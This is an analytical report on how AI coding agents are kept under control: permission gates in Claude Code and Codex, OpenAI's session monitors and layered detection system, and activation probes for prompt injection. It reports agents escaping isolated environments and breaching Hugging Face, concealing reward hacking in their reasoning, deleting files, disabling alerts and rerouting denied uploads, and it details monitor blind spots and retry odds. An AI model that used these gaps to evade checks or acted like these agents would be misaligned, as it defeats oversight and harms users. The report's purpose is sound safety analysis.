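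In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but mistook something the user had said for permission. For example, it identified that the agent was about to force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history, but neither "Clean up the PR" (pull request) nor approval of a similar action an hour earlier mentions overwriting history. Anthropic tried rewording the prompt but found no change that helped more than it hurt. Judges face the same difficulty when they try to infer a user's effective mandate, but a gate also has to decide within moments.

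At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one denial. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a denial, and calls this evidence that the classifier is effective. It may be, but false alarms alone could produce that figure, so on its own it doesn't show that the classifier stopped anything dangerous.

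### A test against human reviewers

Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic compared it with people. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. They knew that somebody was evaluating them but not what the evaluation measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. (Nothing dangerous ran if they did.) Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode. The post gives enough numbers to reconstruct the full comparison:

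| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers blocked 13.6% of the commands, and auto mode blocked 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Testers blocked only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, so adding their decisions to auto mode's would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943.

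The gap is too large to dismiss, but people probably did worse under these conditions than they would in their own work. The testers had no data of their own to lose, and they may have assumed the environment was safe. The post also reports no false-alarm rate for either side on this test. The commands were clearly dangerous, whereas an overeager action tends to look like sensible work. The average tester also does not represent a developer who reads every prompt on their own production system. In March, Anthropic called auto mode "arguably a regression" for somebody who reviews every action carefully.

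Real sessions provide weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had already flagged, rating the harm in each and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. But users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have done so because their work was riskier.

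On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans. Recent versions start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode on every plan.

### Codex Auto-review

OpenAI's Codex runs in a sandbox, which limits what a program can reach. By default, Codex can read files, edit them within a chosen folder and run local commands, but it can't use the network. It must request approval only to go beyond these limits, and Auto-review sends that request to a second Codex agent instead of the user.

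Trębacz and colleagues explain that the agent shouldn't approve its own requests because OpenAI optimises it to complete the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as an obstacle. A separate reviewer model only decides whether a proposed action should run. Using a separate model call also makes the approval policy easier to test and improve. The reviewer at release was GPT-5.4 Thinking on a low reasoning setting. In OpenAI's tests, stronger models were better at spotting risk and working out what the user wanted. However, the reviewer may still make the same mistakes as the agent, since two models from one developer may share blind spots.

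OpenAI's reviewer sees more of the session than Anthropic's classifier does. According to the product's documentation, *Auto-review*, it receives user messages, the updates that the agent shows the user, relevant tool calls and their results, and the exact action awaiting approval. It can also run read-only checks, though it rarely does. It could therefore confirm that job abc123 came from a real query. But it also reads text that an attacker or a persuasive agent may have influenced. It doesn't see the agent's hidden reasoning. The question of whether a checker should see such reasoning also arises for session monitors. Neither company has published a test of both designs on the same actions, so it isn't clear which does better.

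To show the gate at work, Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use:

| Stage | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox, no review | 9,280 |
| Went to Auto-review | 720 |
| Approved | 713 |
| Denied | 7 |
| Denied, then continued by a safer route | 4 |
| Denied, then stopped to ask the user | 3 |

Under manual approval, the user would have faced 720 prompts. With Auto-review they faced three, a 240-fold reduction, in line with OpenAI's general figure of roughly 200. The snapshot doesn't show whether the seven denials were correct or whether any of the 713 approvals were mistakes.

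In a separate measurement on internal sessions from March 2026, Auto-review approved 99.1% of the escalated actions that users had approved. The figure therefore measures agreement with people who, on the evidence above, often don't read the prompts. Some of the remaining 0.9% may be actions that the users should have refused. The result shows that Auto-review rarely blocks actions that users approve, but it doesn't measure how many of the actions that should be blocked are caught.

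To measure how often the reviewer blocks dangerous actions, OpenAI used mostly synthetic cases, because its real traffic contained few such actions. The reviewer denied 90.3% of the overeager actions, which covered unintended data transfers, weakened security settings and irreversible operations. It denied 99.3% of the prompt-injection cases, but these covered only attempts to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. Recall drops to 90.2% when the test also includes destructive deletions and data tampering, according to a footnote. OpenAI says that the reviewer mostly allowed those extra cases because they weren't serious enough to block, and that its researchers often agreed with the reviewer. If so, some cases were mislabeled and the true recall is higher, but OpenAI doesn't say how many.

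OpenAI's 90.3% and Anthropic's 83% recall don't show that OpenAI has the better gate, because OpenAI's test used invented cases and Anthropic's used 52 real overeager actions. Anthropic's classifier also did better on invented cases of data theft than on those real actions.

Trajectory Labs directly compared both products on prompt injection, though Anthropic commissioned the test. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each against both. Attacks succeeded in 5.83% of runs against GPT-5.6 Sol under Auto-review, and in none against three Claude models under auto mode. But attacks on the Claude models succeeded in only 0.09% of runs with no gate, so the test shows little about what auto mode contributed. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol with full access succeeded in 19.03% of runs, so Auto-review and the sandbox around it cut successful attacks by about two thirds. Anthropic notes that the results could change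 with a newer version of Auto-review, which OpenAI released shortly before Anthropic published them.

### What happens after a denial

Both products return each denial to the agent and let it continue, since a gate that ended the session every time would be unusable for long jobs. Auto-review gives its reason. Auto mode did too at launch, but in most sessions it now names only the rule that the action matched. The agent also receives an instruction not to reach the same result by another path. Codex may proceed only by what OpenAI calls a "materially safer" route, and otherwise it must stop and ask. In OpenAI's own use, Codex found an acceptable alternative after more than half of denials. In one of Anthropic's examples, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude then tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do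 next.

Letting the agent try again makes a false alarm cheap, since it usually costs one extra attempt. It also gives a determined or confused agent more chances to get a bad action approved. Suppose that a gate misses 17% of such actions and judges every attempt independently. An agent that tries three times would then get at least one through with probability

1 − 0.83³ ≈ 0.43.

Real attempts at the same goal resemble each other, so the verdicts would probably agree more often than this assumes. The risk still grows with each attempt, and both developers set a limit.

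Auto mode returns to manual approval after 3 denials in a row or 20 in a session. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent would need to take about 5,000 harmless actions to get 20 false denials, although false alarms may cluster when the classifier is wrong about something in the project. Codex ends the agent's current turn after 3 denials in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews. Any outcome other than a denial resets the count of consecutive denials, so the 50-review window is meant to catch an agent that mixes refused requests with harmless ones.

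In March, auto mode ended an unattended session when it reached the limit, because there was no user to return to. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the blocked action still doesn't run, but the agent keeps working. Anthropic's reasoning is that repeated denials usually mean the classifier lacks information about the customer's systems. That is plausible, but the change also removes the automatic stop as a safeguard in sessions that nobody is watching.

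Users can overrule either gate, within limits. In Codex, the user picks the denied action from a list and approves one retry of that exact action. The reviewer receives the approval but can still refuse if policy doesn't allow the user to authorise the action. In Claude Code, a user can also give permission in conversation, but must name the specific danger. "You can force-push" isn't enough, because the user hasn't said which branch the agent may overwrite. These narrow approvals avoid a problem with allow-rules, which let an impatient user permanently authorise a whole class of commands with one click.

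Sometimes the gate produces no verdict because a request times out or the answer is unreadable. If Anthropic's servers return no verdict on an action, Claude Code denies it. This meets one of Ferrando's conditions for a gate that prevents harm, which is that the action must not run if the gate fails. Codex reports a timeout separately from a denial so that the agent doesn't take the timeout as evidence that the action was unsafe.

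### Actions that never reach the gate

Ferrando's conditions also require every action with an effect to pass through the gate. Both developers acknowledge that their products do not meet this condition. Auto-review checks only requests to leave the sandbox, which made up 7.2% of actions in the snapshot, so it would not check an agent's deletion of the wrong file within its permitted folder. Auto mode likewise allows most edits inside the project folder without checking them. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring the Permission Gate* that auto mode missed 81.0% of unauthorised actions on deliberately ambiguous tasks, partly because 36.8% of all actions that changed something never went to the classifier. They attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to the different workload.

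The exemptions are meant to save time, and they are based on the assumption that mistakes inside the boundary are visible and reversible. That is true of an edit to a source file with a recorded history, but not of a change to a file with no second copy, like the backup of production passwords in the tidying example. A narrower boundary would send more actions to review, which would take more time and cause more false alarms. OpenAI recommends adjusting the sandbox before adjusting the reviewer. If too many routine actions need approval, it advises customers to widen the sandbox slightly so that those actions don't go to the reviewer.

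The second model also can't block an action if it isn't running. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI on reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted users' files. Sottiaux said this happened most often when the user had given Codex full access and neither the sandbox nor Auto-review was running. The model tried to define a temporary folder and mistakenly deleted the user's home folder instead.

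The developers promise little even for the actions these systems do examine. Anthropic states in its documentation that auto mode "does not guarantee safety". Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled Auto-review into approving commands, and do not expect this kind of system ever to give firm guarantees. They also warn against relying on Auto-review to stop a model that deliberately hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or stay inside the sandbox. Internally, OpenAI (2026) combines Auto-review with network restrictions, fixed rules for particular commands and detailed logs that its security team can search.

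For high-stakes changes to production systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves. Vorwerck describes a Gusto engineer who turns auto mode off and verifies each call by hand when working on live infrastructure, and a platform manager at Garner Health who doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people. Reviewing a few important actions should be easier than reviewing hundreds of trivial ones, but Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in their sessions, before they had much time to tire.

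## What can be found by reading whole sessions?

An agent can depart from its instructions without taking any single action that a gate would refuse. Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a failing test. The agent changes the function under test, then a shared library that the function uses, then the settings of every project that depends on the library. Each change follows from the one before, so a reviewer who looked only at the latest step might approve it. Someone reading the whole session would see how far the work had moved from the request.

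Reading whole sessions also helps with repeated attempts after a refusal. Claude Code and Codex both count denials, but a count doesn't show whether the action that was eventually allowed serves the same purpose as the ones the gate refused. A session monitor can connect them because it has access to the earlier attempts.

Reading the whole session can also explain an action that looks hostile in isolation. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* mentions an agent that disabled security alerts. The user had told it not to send Slack messages, and the agent took this to cover monitoring notifications as well. In another internal case, an automated process asked an agent for the time hundreds of times, and the agent eventually answered with commands, including one to delete the user's login keys. OpenAI thought this looked more like extreme confusion than a serious attack. That interpretation is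 open to dispute, but nobody could consider it without seeing the hundreds of earlier messages.

Longer sessions also give an agent more opportunities to go wrong. If an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of departing from its instructions at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one departure is 2% in a 20-step session and 63% in a 1,000-step session. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a long-running model exposed new kinds of failure that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model and used those failures to write new tests.

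### OpenAI's monitor of March 2026

In March 2026, OpenAI described a monitor for the coding agents that its own employees use. The monitor used GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of OpenAI's strongest models at the time, to read everything the agent had seen and done, including its chain of thought, the text a model writes to work through a problem before it acts. The monitor covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic, and most of the remainder came from custom or local set-ups. More serious cases went to human reviewers within 30 minutes.

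SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that the monitor read tens of millions of sessions over five months. About 1,000 of them raised alerts of moderate severity, many because employees were testing the system. No real session reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming, where a model pursues a hidden aim. The monitor also found agents trying to get around restrictions and upload files to the public internet. OpenAI attributed this mostly to eagerness to finish the user's task.

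Even if there were only ten million sessions, 1,000 alerts would be one per 10,000 sessions. The rate could be this low because agents rarely depart from their instructions or because the monitor misses most cases. As evidence of recall, OpenAI says the monitor flagged every incident that employees had reported separately, as well as others. But employees report only what they notice, and those incidents are probably easier to detect. The deliberate tests would be a better measure of recall if OpenAI also counted the tests that raised no alert.

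The same doubt applies to the absence of top-level alerts. If the monitor caught every such case, finding none in ten million sessions would put the true rate below about 3 in ten million, at 95% confidence. If it caught only a tenth of them, the limit would be about 3 in a million.

This monitor read sessions after they had ended, so it could report an upload but not stop it. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, a faster version could eventually check actions before they run, which would let it block them.

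### Coverage and delay in the Hugging Face incident

A monitor's coverage figure applies only to the traffic included in the count. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations escaped their isolated environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published in August, OpenAI acknowledges that its reasoning monitors did not run on those evaluations, although they covered many training runs and a large majority of internal coding work. The evaluations also ran without Auto-review and other protections that OpenAI gives its customers.

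Some signals did appear without the monitors. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports an alert from a security tool on 27 June, and OpenAI's account supplies the other dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent exchanging messages and using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert |
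| 5 July | The security team opens an incident after an internal service fails |
| 11 July | Agents first run commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual use of credentials starts OpenAI's investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the activity to Hugging Face |

The 19 July alert came about seven weeks after the first observation and eight days after the break-in. It came from security software that monitors account activity, not from anything that read the agents' transcripts.

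More monitoring alone would not have fixed the earlier part of the delay. Somebody had seen the behaviour in late May, but the people who led the response on 5 July did not know about it or understand its significance. They repaired the service and let the evaluations resume, and the agents kept running while people worked out what was happening. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on who must respond and who can stop a run. For the most severe alerts, responders must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

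OpenAI later replayed the recorded behaviour through its improved monitors. In August, it said that they would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. In October, after further changes, it said the alert would have come about 30 minutes after the first escape and more than 30 hours before the breach. These figures are encouraging, but a new incident would probably be harder to catch, because OpenAI had used what it learned from its investigation to improve a monitor's recall on the same kinds of behaviour. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) also notes that nobody has published an independent validation of the replay.

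A live case from September is better evidence of speed. A model in training reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training its most advanced models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. But one success can't establish recall, because we don't know from it how many escapes the monitors missed.

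### Why most alerts can be false

Reading more sessions creates a different problem, because nearly all of them are harmless. Suppose a monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate reads one million sessions, and 1 in 1,000 of them contains a departure from the model's instructions.

- Of the 1,000 departing sessions, it flags 900.
- Of the 999,000 compliant sessions, it flags 9,990.

The monitor classifies about 99% of all sessions correctly, but only 900 of its 10,890 alerts, or about 8%, are real. Reviewing the alerts at ten minutes each would take about 1,800 hours. Reviewers with that workload may start dismissing alerts without reading them, much as users do with permission prompts.

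A second stage that examines only the flagged sessions can change this considerably. It starts with a group in which 8% are departures, instead of 0.1%, so the same accuracy produces far more useful alerts. The result depends on how many false alerts the second stage can clear:

| Review process | Real departures flagged | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
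| Second stage equally accurate, with independent errors | 810 | 100 | 89% |
| Second stage clears 95% of false alerts and loses a ninth of real ones | 800 | 500 | 62% |
| Second stage clears half of false alerts and loses a tenth of real ones | 810 | 4,995 | 14% |

The third row uses approximate rates from the second stage of Anthropic's auto mode, although Anthropic measured them on single actions rather than sessions. The second row is probably too optimistic, because both stages may wrongly flag a session for the same reason, such as when an agent deletes a database that the user really did ask it to delete. A second stage is more likely to correct the first if it has other evidence, such as a record of who owned the database.

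As in auto mode, the second stage can't catch the 100 departures that the first missed, so designers usually give the first stage a low threshold for flagging.

In the March figures, OpenAI counted about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity in total. A false-positive rate of 1% would have produced at least 100,000 false alerts in ten million sessions, so OpenAI's threshold for those alerts must have been much stricter than the one in this example. A stricter threshold keeps the workload manageable, but it may have reduced recall.

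### The layered system of October 2026

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes a system of four layers, numbered 0 to 3, followed by a human response. NDTV Profit gives the fullest press account of how the layers work.

Layer 0 consists of activation probes, small classifiers that read the model's internal numerical states instead of its text. OpenAI sets them to catch as much as possible, even if this causes false alarms. Sessions they flag go to Layer 1, along with a random 5% of the activity they don't flag. Training runs for the most advanced models and employees' Codex sessions skip the probes and go directly to Layer 1.

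In Layer 1, a language model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool calls, and looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations. For the training runs and Codex sessions, it runs at the end of each turn and whenever the agent compacts its context. OpenAI is moving towards running it at least every 30 minutes. Frequent checks matter for agents that work for hours, because a monitor that runs only at the end of a session could detect a problem hours late.

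If the reviewer flags something, an investigating agent takes over in Layer 2. It can read the available transcripts from before and after each compaction, check what an evaluation was meant to test, and run code in an isolated environment to examine the evidence. OpenAI uses one investigator for security incidents that may need immediate action and another for behaviour that researchers should study.

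Layer 3 applies to sensitive work, including training, evaluations and internal Codex use. It compares the transcript with evidence from outside the conversation, such as network logs and records of earlier incidents. For example, an agent may write that it stayed within its environment when the network log shows a connection to another server. The security investigator then decides whether to alert a person. For other work, the Layer 2 investigator can alert a person directly. Urgent alerts usually reach the security and training teams within 15 minutes, and some critical ones pause the work automatically.

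Diario TI adds that the Layer 1 reviewer gets the same context that the agent had when it acted. That is a fair basis for judging what information the agent had, but the reviewer may miss any limit that an earlier compaction dropped, as auto mode's classifier can. The Layer 2 investigator could find that limit in the older transcript, but it examines only what Layer 1 flags. Running the reviewer at every compaction helps with actions taken before the summary, but not with later ones.

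#### The random sample and the cost of review

OpenAI takes the 5% sample because it is still assessing whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. A probe might miss every example of a kind that is new to it, and nobody would find out without the sample.

The sample catches few individual departures. If the probes missed 100 departing sessions in a million, the sample would include about five of them, and a reviewer with 90% recall would flag four or five. The sample is more useful for estimating how many departures the probes missed, since each one found represents about 20 in the traffic that the probes passed. It is also better at catching recurring problems. A problem that occurs in a single session has a 5% chance of appearing in the sample, but one that occurs in 45 sessions has a 90% chance of appearing at least once (1 − 0.95⁴⁵ ≈ 0.90).

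Cost is the main reason to put probes first. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026) reports that, for detecting attempts to get past a model's safety rules, probes cost orders of magnitude less than classifiers built on language models. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both run probes first. Suppose that a review by a language model costs 100 times as much as a probe, and that the probes flag 10% of a million sessions. The reviewer then reads 100,000 flagged sessions and 45,000 from the random sample, and the total cost is 15.5% of the cost of reviewing every session. The random sample accounts for nearly a third of that total, and it would still cost almost 5% of a full review if the probes flagged nothing.

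#### What the system covers

The October system monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. It also monitors all internal Codex traffic and most work by models that OpenAI considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company monitored all internal deployments that use tools and most other deployments of its frontier models.

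METR, an outside AI safety research group, gave a lower estimate of the earlier coverage. It found that OpenAI's monitoring could reach only about 75–94% of internal traffic from agents running on GPT-5.5 or stronger models, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*. The 99.9% figure from March covered only coding traffic, so the two don't necessarily conflict.

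OpenAI does not routinely send customers' flagged sessions to its own human reviewers, partly for privacy reasons. Where the product supports it, the system can pause the conversation and ask the user to look at what happened, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams. This leaves the final judgment to someone who knows what the agent was supposed to do but may have little experience investigating agents.

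### Should a checker read the model's reasoning?

OpenAI's monitors read the agent's reasoning, while Anthropic removes the reasoning before its auto mode classifier judges an action. There are good arguments for both approaches, and they differ partly because OpenAI's systems are monitors, while Anthropic's classifier is a gate that decides whether an action can proceed.

The main argument for reading a model's reasoning is that it can reveal an intention before the model acts on it. OpenAI's August account describes an agent told to recreate a piece of software. It obtained the original, considered whether submitting a copy would be allowed, and wrote, "We just need solve. Fine." The submission alone might have looked like excellent work. Another agent noted that it had "diverged" from its original task, which a monitor would otherwise have to infer from many separate steps.

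OpenAI found its reasoning monitors "very effective" on the records of the July incident. But its retrospective review covered actions and final outputs as well as reasoning, so the result doesn't show how much the reasoning contributed. A fair comparison would give one monitor the complete transcript and another the same transcript without the reasoning.

Anthropic is concerned that an agent's explanation could persuade the checker. In one example from the July records, an agent had doubts about an action, then wrote that "authorization" had arrived and continued. The permission came from another agent, which had no authority to give it. A checker that accepted this reasoning would have recorded the action as authorised. A session monitor has time to look up who gave the permission, but a gate has to decide within moments. It is therefore reasonable to exclude the reasoning from a gate's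 check and include it in a later investigation.

Reasoning can also cause false alarms. Some agents in the July incident considered joining the others and decided against it because the activity was unethical. A monitor that flagged every mention of a forbidden action would flag these agents too, although they were following their instructions. The reviewer has to compare what the agent considered with what it then did.

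#### When reasoning stops being informative

Training can make a model's reasoning less useful to a checker. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. If the grader also reads the reasoning and lowers the score whenever the model writes that it plans to cheat, the model can raise its score either by not cheating or by cheating without writing about it. The grader rewards both equally if it has no other way to detect the cheating.

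NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI observed agents that continued to exploit flaws in their scoring while concealing this in their reasoning. To avoid encouraging such concealment, OpenAI leaves an attempt's reward unchanged when a monitor flags it, and keeps the attempt in training. The flagged behaviour is still rewarded, however, so training may reinforce it. OpenAI is separately expanding graders that assess how a model completed its task, which could correct the behaviour without penalising a model for writing down its plans.

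Developers have not always kept monitors separate from rewards. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* discusses OpenAI's discovery that graders had read the reasoning of some recent models during training. OpenAI presented evidence that this had not damaged monitorability, its term for how reliably a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. The reviewer, who works outside OpenAI, mostly agreed with the analysis. This is reassuring about those models, but the same mistake could do more damage in a longer or differently designed training run.

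In September 2026, OpenAI gave monitoring a limited role in its system card for GPT-6 Astra, the document that describes the model's risks. It said that the main protection for large-scale external use is the model's underlying alignment, meaning its disposition to behave as intended, and that "there is no substitute for this." OpenAI valued monitoring mainly for giving people a better view of misbehaviour. The commentary *Astra is hard to monitor* praises these statements but argues that OpenAI downplays how much monitorability has already been lost. In November, OpenAI said that it evaluates monitorability both during training and before deployment.

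A loss of monitorability affects the value of a suspicious remark and the value of its absence differently. In the earlier example, 1,000 of the million sessions were departures. If half of the departing agents reveal their intention in their reasoning, and 1% of compliant sessions contain a similar-looking remark, a session with such a remark has a 4.8% chance of being a departure, nearly 50 times the starting rate of 0.1%. A session without one has a 0.05% chance, about half the starting rate.

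If only a tenth of the departing agents reveal their intention, an incriminating remark still raises the chance of a departure to 1%, ten times the starting rate. But in a session without one, the chance is 0.09%, almost the same as the starting rate. Incriminating remarks are therefore worth investigating even in a model that seldom makes them, but reasoning without such remarks is almost no evidence that the model followed its instructions.

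A checker could account for this by scoring how suspicious the actions look on their own, scoring them again with the reasoning included, and keeping the higher score. A persuasive explanation then couldn't lower a bad action's score. However, the checker would need a second reading and would raise more false alarms when agents consider a forbidden step and reject it.

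## Can departure from instructions be detected in the model's internal activity?

A model that stops writing down its plans still computes every word it produces, and software on the same machine can record the intermediate numbers in that computation, called activations. Activation probes, such as those in the first layer of OpenAI's monitoring system, use these activations. Prompt injection is a convenient test case because researchers who plant an instruction know exactly when the model reads it.

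### Activations and linear probes

A language model converts each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a token's list using its current numbers and the lists of earlier tokens. The last token's list therefore draws on the whole context, and the model uses it to choose the next token. A list usually has thousands of numbers, and no engineer assigned a meaning to any of them.

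A linear probe takes a list of numbers representing the model's internal activity, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the results plus a constant. If the total is high enough, the probe flags a departure from instructions. Training adjusts the weights until examples labelled as following instructions get different totals from those labelled as departing from them. In geometric terms, each list is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and the probe places a flat boundary between the two groups of points.

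A linear probe, which separates activations with a flat boundary, can miss information that is there. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a case in which linear probes at first failed to recover the state of a game board from a network's activations. More complex probes got the error rate as low as 1.7%, and linear probes succeeded once researchers changed what they were looking for. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the information.

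### Comparing the model before and after it reads

Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, used a linear probe to detect what they call task drift, where instructions in outside data pull a model away from the user's task. Unlike the instruction drift of long dialogues, this can happen in a single step. They recorded the last token's activations when the model had read only the user's task, and again when it had also read a document. The probe classifies the difference:

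d = h(task and document) − h(task)

p = σ(w·d + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here h is the list of activations at a chosen layer, w is the list of weights, b is the constant, and σ converts the total into a probability that the document contains an injected instruction.

Suppose that each list has only two numbers, the weights are 1 and 2, and the constant is −2. With invented activations, the calculation looks like this:

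| Case | After task | After document | Difference | Total | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A, clean document | (2, 1) | (2.3, 1.2) | (0.3, 0.2) | −1.3 | 0.21 |
| Task A, injected instruction | (2, 1) | (3.1, 2.6) | (1.1, 1.6) | 2.3 | 0.91 |
| Task B, clean document | (4, 3) | (4.3, 3.2) | (0.3, 0.2) | −1.3 | 0.21 |

The third row shows why subtraction helps. Task B has different starting activations, so its final activations are higher than the injected case's even though its document is clean. A probe that applied the same weights to the final activations would score the clean document higher than the injected one.

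For training, the researchers combined questions and simple tasks with Wikipedia-style paragraphs. They made about 418,000 clean examples and as many with an extra instruction in the paragraph, such as a trivia question. They deliberately left malicious instructions out of the training set but included them in the test set, which had about 31,000 clean examples and as many with an extra instruction.

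The researchers tested six models with 3.8 billion to 70 billion parameters. They report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a probe scores a random injected example above a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. At the best layer they tested in each model, the probes had AUCs between 0.994 and 0.999. On a harder private collection, with longer documents, several languages and computer code, a probe's AUC was 0.934 without retraining and 0.989 after retraining.

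These results are dated because the models are old and each test involved a single task and its data rather than an agent's long session. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested probes on agents that make many tool calls. They used eight open-weight models, the largest with 2.8 trillion parameters, and classified the activations directly instead of subtracting an earlier state. The probes scored between 0.934 and 0.979 on applications, attacks and system prompts absent from training. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose each model's best layer using the test data.

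### What an alert means

A probe of this kind detects that the model has read an injected instruction, which doesn't prove that the model obeyed it. Abdelnabi and colleagues checked this with a second probe, which measures how far a document has moved the model's activations. They ran the attacks and had GPT-4 sort the answers by whether the model had carried out the injected task. The average distance was similar in both groups.

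However, the distance seems to reflect whether a model treats text as an instruction. The researchers asked the model Mixtral to summarise old chat logs, which are full of requests. The average distance was 1.15 when the prompt only described the text as a conversation. It fell to 0.54, the level of an ordinary clean document, when the prompt included an emphatic instruction to ignore any requests in the log. A model can apparently register something as an instruction and still not follow it.

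The opposite case, in which the agent obeys the attacker, matters more for safety. Dong and colleagues selected attacks that had fooled the agent and tested their probes on them. The probes scored 0.999 and 0.992 on the two models tested, so the attacks were detectable in the models' internal activity even though the agent obeyed them. The researchers then had software start the model's reasoning with a short warning about injections whenever the probe's score was high. On difficult tasks, this cut the success rate of attacks on Qwen3.5-27B from 34.6% to zero.

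Many correct detections of injected text become false alarms if an operator counts only actual disobedience as a departure. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026), agents carried out the attacker's task in 9–30% of runs with one common style of attack. A detector that flagged every run with that attack would raise 70–91% of its alerts on agents that had not carried out the task. Such alerts still help operators decide which sessions to examine, but they should not count as violations.

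A probe for disobedience itself would need examples labelled by what the agent did. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) comes closer to this by labelling whole sessions as safe or unsafe, and reports that an agent's internal states reveal risk more reliably than the outputs of guard models. But a user may authorise a risky action or forbid a harmless one, so an unsafe session is not the same as a disobedient one. The subtraction method is also little help when an overeager agent deletes a backup while tidying a folder, because there is no hostile text whose effect it could measure.

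### Shortcuts in the training data

A classifier learns whatever separates its training examples, which may not be what the researchers meant to detect. In the usual tests on agents, the negative examples come from other moments of the same attacked sessions. The injected text tends to arrive at predictable points and makes the tool result longer. To test whether such cues were enough, Kale and Vishwanath trained a classifier on seven numbers, such as the step count and the length of the latest tool result, with no access to the model. Its AUC was 0.91 to 0.98, close to the probes' scores. Their work extends *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026), which warned of this problem and reported that a classifier using only such metadata separated its examples perfectly.

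Dong and colleagues found that the gap between training and test scores narrowed as they added data, and took this as a sign that their probe relied less on shortcuts. That reasoning fails if a shortcut also works in the test data, as position in the conversation does here. However, their probe also did well on two other collections of attacks, so it had probably learned more than patterns specific to one benchmark.

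To find out how much more, Kale and Vishwanath compared each attack with the same moment in a session without the injection, and with harmless text in the same format. They then added cases like these to the training data and used a slightly different linear classifier. The table gives the median share of cases flagged across six models:

| Case | Known applications: usual training | Known applications: added cases | New applications: usual training | New applications: added cases |
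|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same moment, no injection | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Harmless text formatted like an attack | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instruction to a human reader | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Attack in plain text | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

Most of the improvement came from the data, because the new classifier still flagged most harmless cases in known applications when trained only on the usual examples. The last row shows a drawback of the improved probe, which missed 42% of the plain-text attacks in new applications. For most of the models, it mainly missed attacks that the agent ignored.

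If 1% of tool results carried an attack, the usual probe would send a projected 315,000 of every million results to a second check, and the improved probe would send 74,000. Even if both caught all 10,000 attacks, only about 3% and 14% of their alerts, respectively, would be real. These figures use the default cut-off, and a stricter one changes the comparison. When the researchers set the cut-off so that only 1% of a new application's normal results raised an alert, the usual probe caught 87% of the successful attacks and the improved probe caught 74%. A simple filter based only on the words of the tool result also caught 87%. But the probe's cut-off carried over better to new applications. With a cut-off set on the training applications, the probe caught 82% in new ones, while the word filter caught 38%.

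### Long inputs and cost in production

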